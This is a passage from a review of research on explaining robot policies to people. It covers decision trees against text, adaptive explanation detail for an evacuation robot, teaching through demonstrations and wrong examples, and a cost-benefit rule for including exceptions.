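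where $a$ stands for after and $b$ for before the explanation, $\delta$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and $c$ is confidence from 0.2 to 1. Someone who first gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.8 and then the right one with full confidence would gain 1.8 points on that video.

People given the tree scored 2.5 points higher than those given the simplified text, and people given the program scored 1.4 points higher. People with the tree also got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than those with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than those with the basic text, so plainer wording did not visibly improve accuracy. A tree may work better because readers can see which conditions apply and skip the other branches, while in a text they have to search for the relevant sentence.

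Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001). Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that preference and performance trade off, with people finding text more usable. But they report no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and either text format, so their results support a narrower claim. Trust did not differ significantly between any formats.

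The simplified text did better relative to the tree and the program among people with little computer science experience than among those with more. Even in the less experienced group, it probably didn't do better than the tree. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, so the tree could hardly have done better overall if it had been worse for everyone else. People with more experience also rated the texts less favourably relative to the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

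Zhou (2023), in *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation on different gaming*, found no evidence that adapting the amount of detail in an AI teammate's explanations to people's gaming expertise improved their experience. The 42 participants worked with the AI in a simulated rescue.

### Stopping at the right level of detail

A program can add detail to an explanation until the person has enough, instead of fixing the amount in advance. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) built such a program in *Are We On The Same Page?* for a robot that guides someone out of an office building after an earthquake. The person remembers the building as it was before the earthquake, so the robot's route may look wrong. The robot can explain a whole group of changes at once, such as a power cut, or a single change, such as a locked door or a broken elevator.

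The program estimates which route the person would choose with their present knowledge. If that route differs from the robot's, the program picks the explanation with the highest expected value, which it has learned through reinforcement learning, and adds the explanation to its estimate of what the person knows. It repeats this until the two routes match. It does not have to explain differences that do not affect the route.

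The researchers compared this with two earlier methods that do not group the changes. One gives the explanations in a carefully chosen order, and the other spreads them out as the robot moves. The researchers also inserted three random actions among 36, and participants had to notice when the robot acted strangely.

| Method | Explanations per scenario | Accuracy | Actions that people questioned |
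|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the level of detail | 4.3 | 94% | 3.2 |
| Spreads the details out | 9.3 | 87% | 4.7 |
| Orders the details | 9.0 | 78% | 7.2 |

People also reported the lowest mental demand with the adjustable method. But the accuracy figure is hard to interpret because Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama describe it as the share of people's responses that matched the program's output (51 of 54), so it may partly measure how well the program predicted those responses. The number of actions people questioned is more informative. With the adjustable method, it averaged close to the true number of three, although an average doesn't show whether people questioned the right actions.

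Grouping explanations by common cause may have mattered as much as reducing their number. Someone who hears that the power is out can work out that the elevator has stopped, so the shorter explanation keeps much of the detail. The study cannot separate the two effects because no group received equally few explanations without this grouping.

### Easy cases, hard cases and mistakes

Lee and colleagues taught people policies without words, by showing them what a robot did. Participants knew which things affected its score but not by how much. Suppose each step lowers the score by 1 and mud lowers it by $m$. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, then $m \ge 2$. If it crosses mud rather than take four extra steps, then $m \le 4$. A person who sees only the first demonstration might expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour.

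The 216 participants watched demonstrations by robots in three small worlds and then predicted the robots' routes in new situations. Half saw demonstrations that became gradually more informative. For the others, a program estimated what the learner believed and chose the demonstration that would correct those beliefs most, so even early demonstrations could be surprising.

Overall, people did about equally well with the two approaches. On easy tests, they got 90% right after the gradual demonstrations and 83% after the surprising ones. On hard tests, they got 37% right after the gradual demonstrations and 44% after the surprising ones, a difference that only just reached significance (p = 0.048). The surprising demonstrations also took more mental effort.

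Lee and colleagues also tested whether introducing the features one or two at a time helped, for example mud before charging stations. On average it made no significant difference, perhaps because each world had only three features. It seemed to help people who saw surprising demonstrations, who got 91% of the easy tests right with it and 75% without it. They also reported the most effort of any group, so a gradual introduction may be most useful when the rest of the lesson is demanding.

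Feedback may matter more than order. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), a combination of demonstrations, tests, feedback and remedial lessons reduced people's *regret* by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the reward lost by choosing a worse route than the robot's. The result doesn't show how much each part contributed.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) used a technique from mathematics teaching in which students explain and correct a wrong answer. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and answered test questions along the way. One group only predicted the robot's route, another also explained its predictions, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. Narayan took the wrong routes from common mistakes in earlier studies.

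The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, regret, mental load or rated understanding. When thirty people returned about a day later, the two groups that had written explanations answered slightly more questions correctly than before, while the other group answered fewer. Narayan suggests that the techniques improve retention, but this difference was far from significant (p = 0.59). The group with the largest fall in regret had only eight people left.

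Narayan also credits the 2022 study with showing that lessons of increasing difficulty improve predictions. That study had no group that saw demonstrations in random order, and Lee and colleagues write that their earlier attempt at such lessons produced no significant gains. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for robot policies is still weak.

Some people seem to learn from demonstrations by working out the why-explanation for themselves. Of the 25 people who gave written explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about the costs and benefits behind the robot's choices, and they generally predicted its routes better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. More capable learners may reason this way more often, so the study does not show that teaching people to do so would help.

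### The exception that matters

Someone who has learned that the delivery robot avoids mud will predict its route correctly unless the detour around the mud is too long. If this happens on one journey in fifty, the short rule will be right 98% of the time, and a test on typical journeys will hardly reveal the problem. In the study by Lee and colleagues, a test with only easy questions would have favoured the gradual demonstrations and missed their disadvantage on hard questions.

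The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* points out that Occam's razor favours the simpler account only when all other things are equal. They are not equal when the simpler rule fails in known cases that the other rule covers, so the razor does not justify leaving out the exception.

But adding every exception has a cost too, because everyone has to read past the details that do not concern them. A detail is worth including if

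$$p \times L > r$$

where $p$ is the chance that the person will make a mistake without it, $L$ is the harm from that mistake, and $r$ is the cost of taking it in. The owner of a robot vacuum who wants to know how much of the floor to tidy can manage with a rough rule, since a mistake means only a missed patch of carpet. An engineer who certifies a delivery robot needs the exceptions, and has time to study them. For a driver whose car is about to brake, $r$ is high, so only the most urgent information is worth giving.

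The format of an explanation affects $r$. In a decision tree, an exception on another branch adds little effort for the reader, while in a spoken message every listener has to hear it. A designer who needs to cover many exceptions can therefore sometimes reorganise the explanation instead of shortening it.

How much an explanation can leave out also depends on whether the person can get more detail later. The earthquake robot can leave out a locked door that is not on the current route, because it can mention the door if the route changes. A printed guide can't add it later, so it has to include the door.
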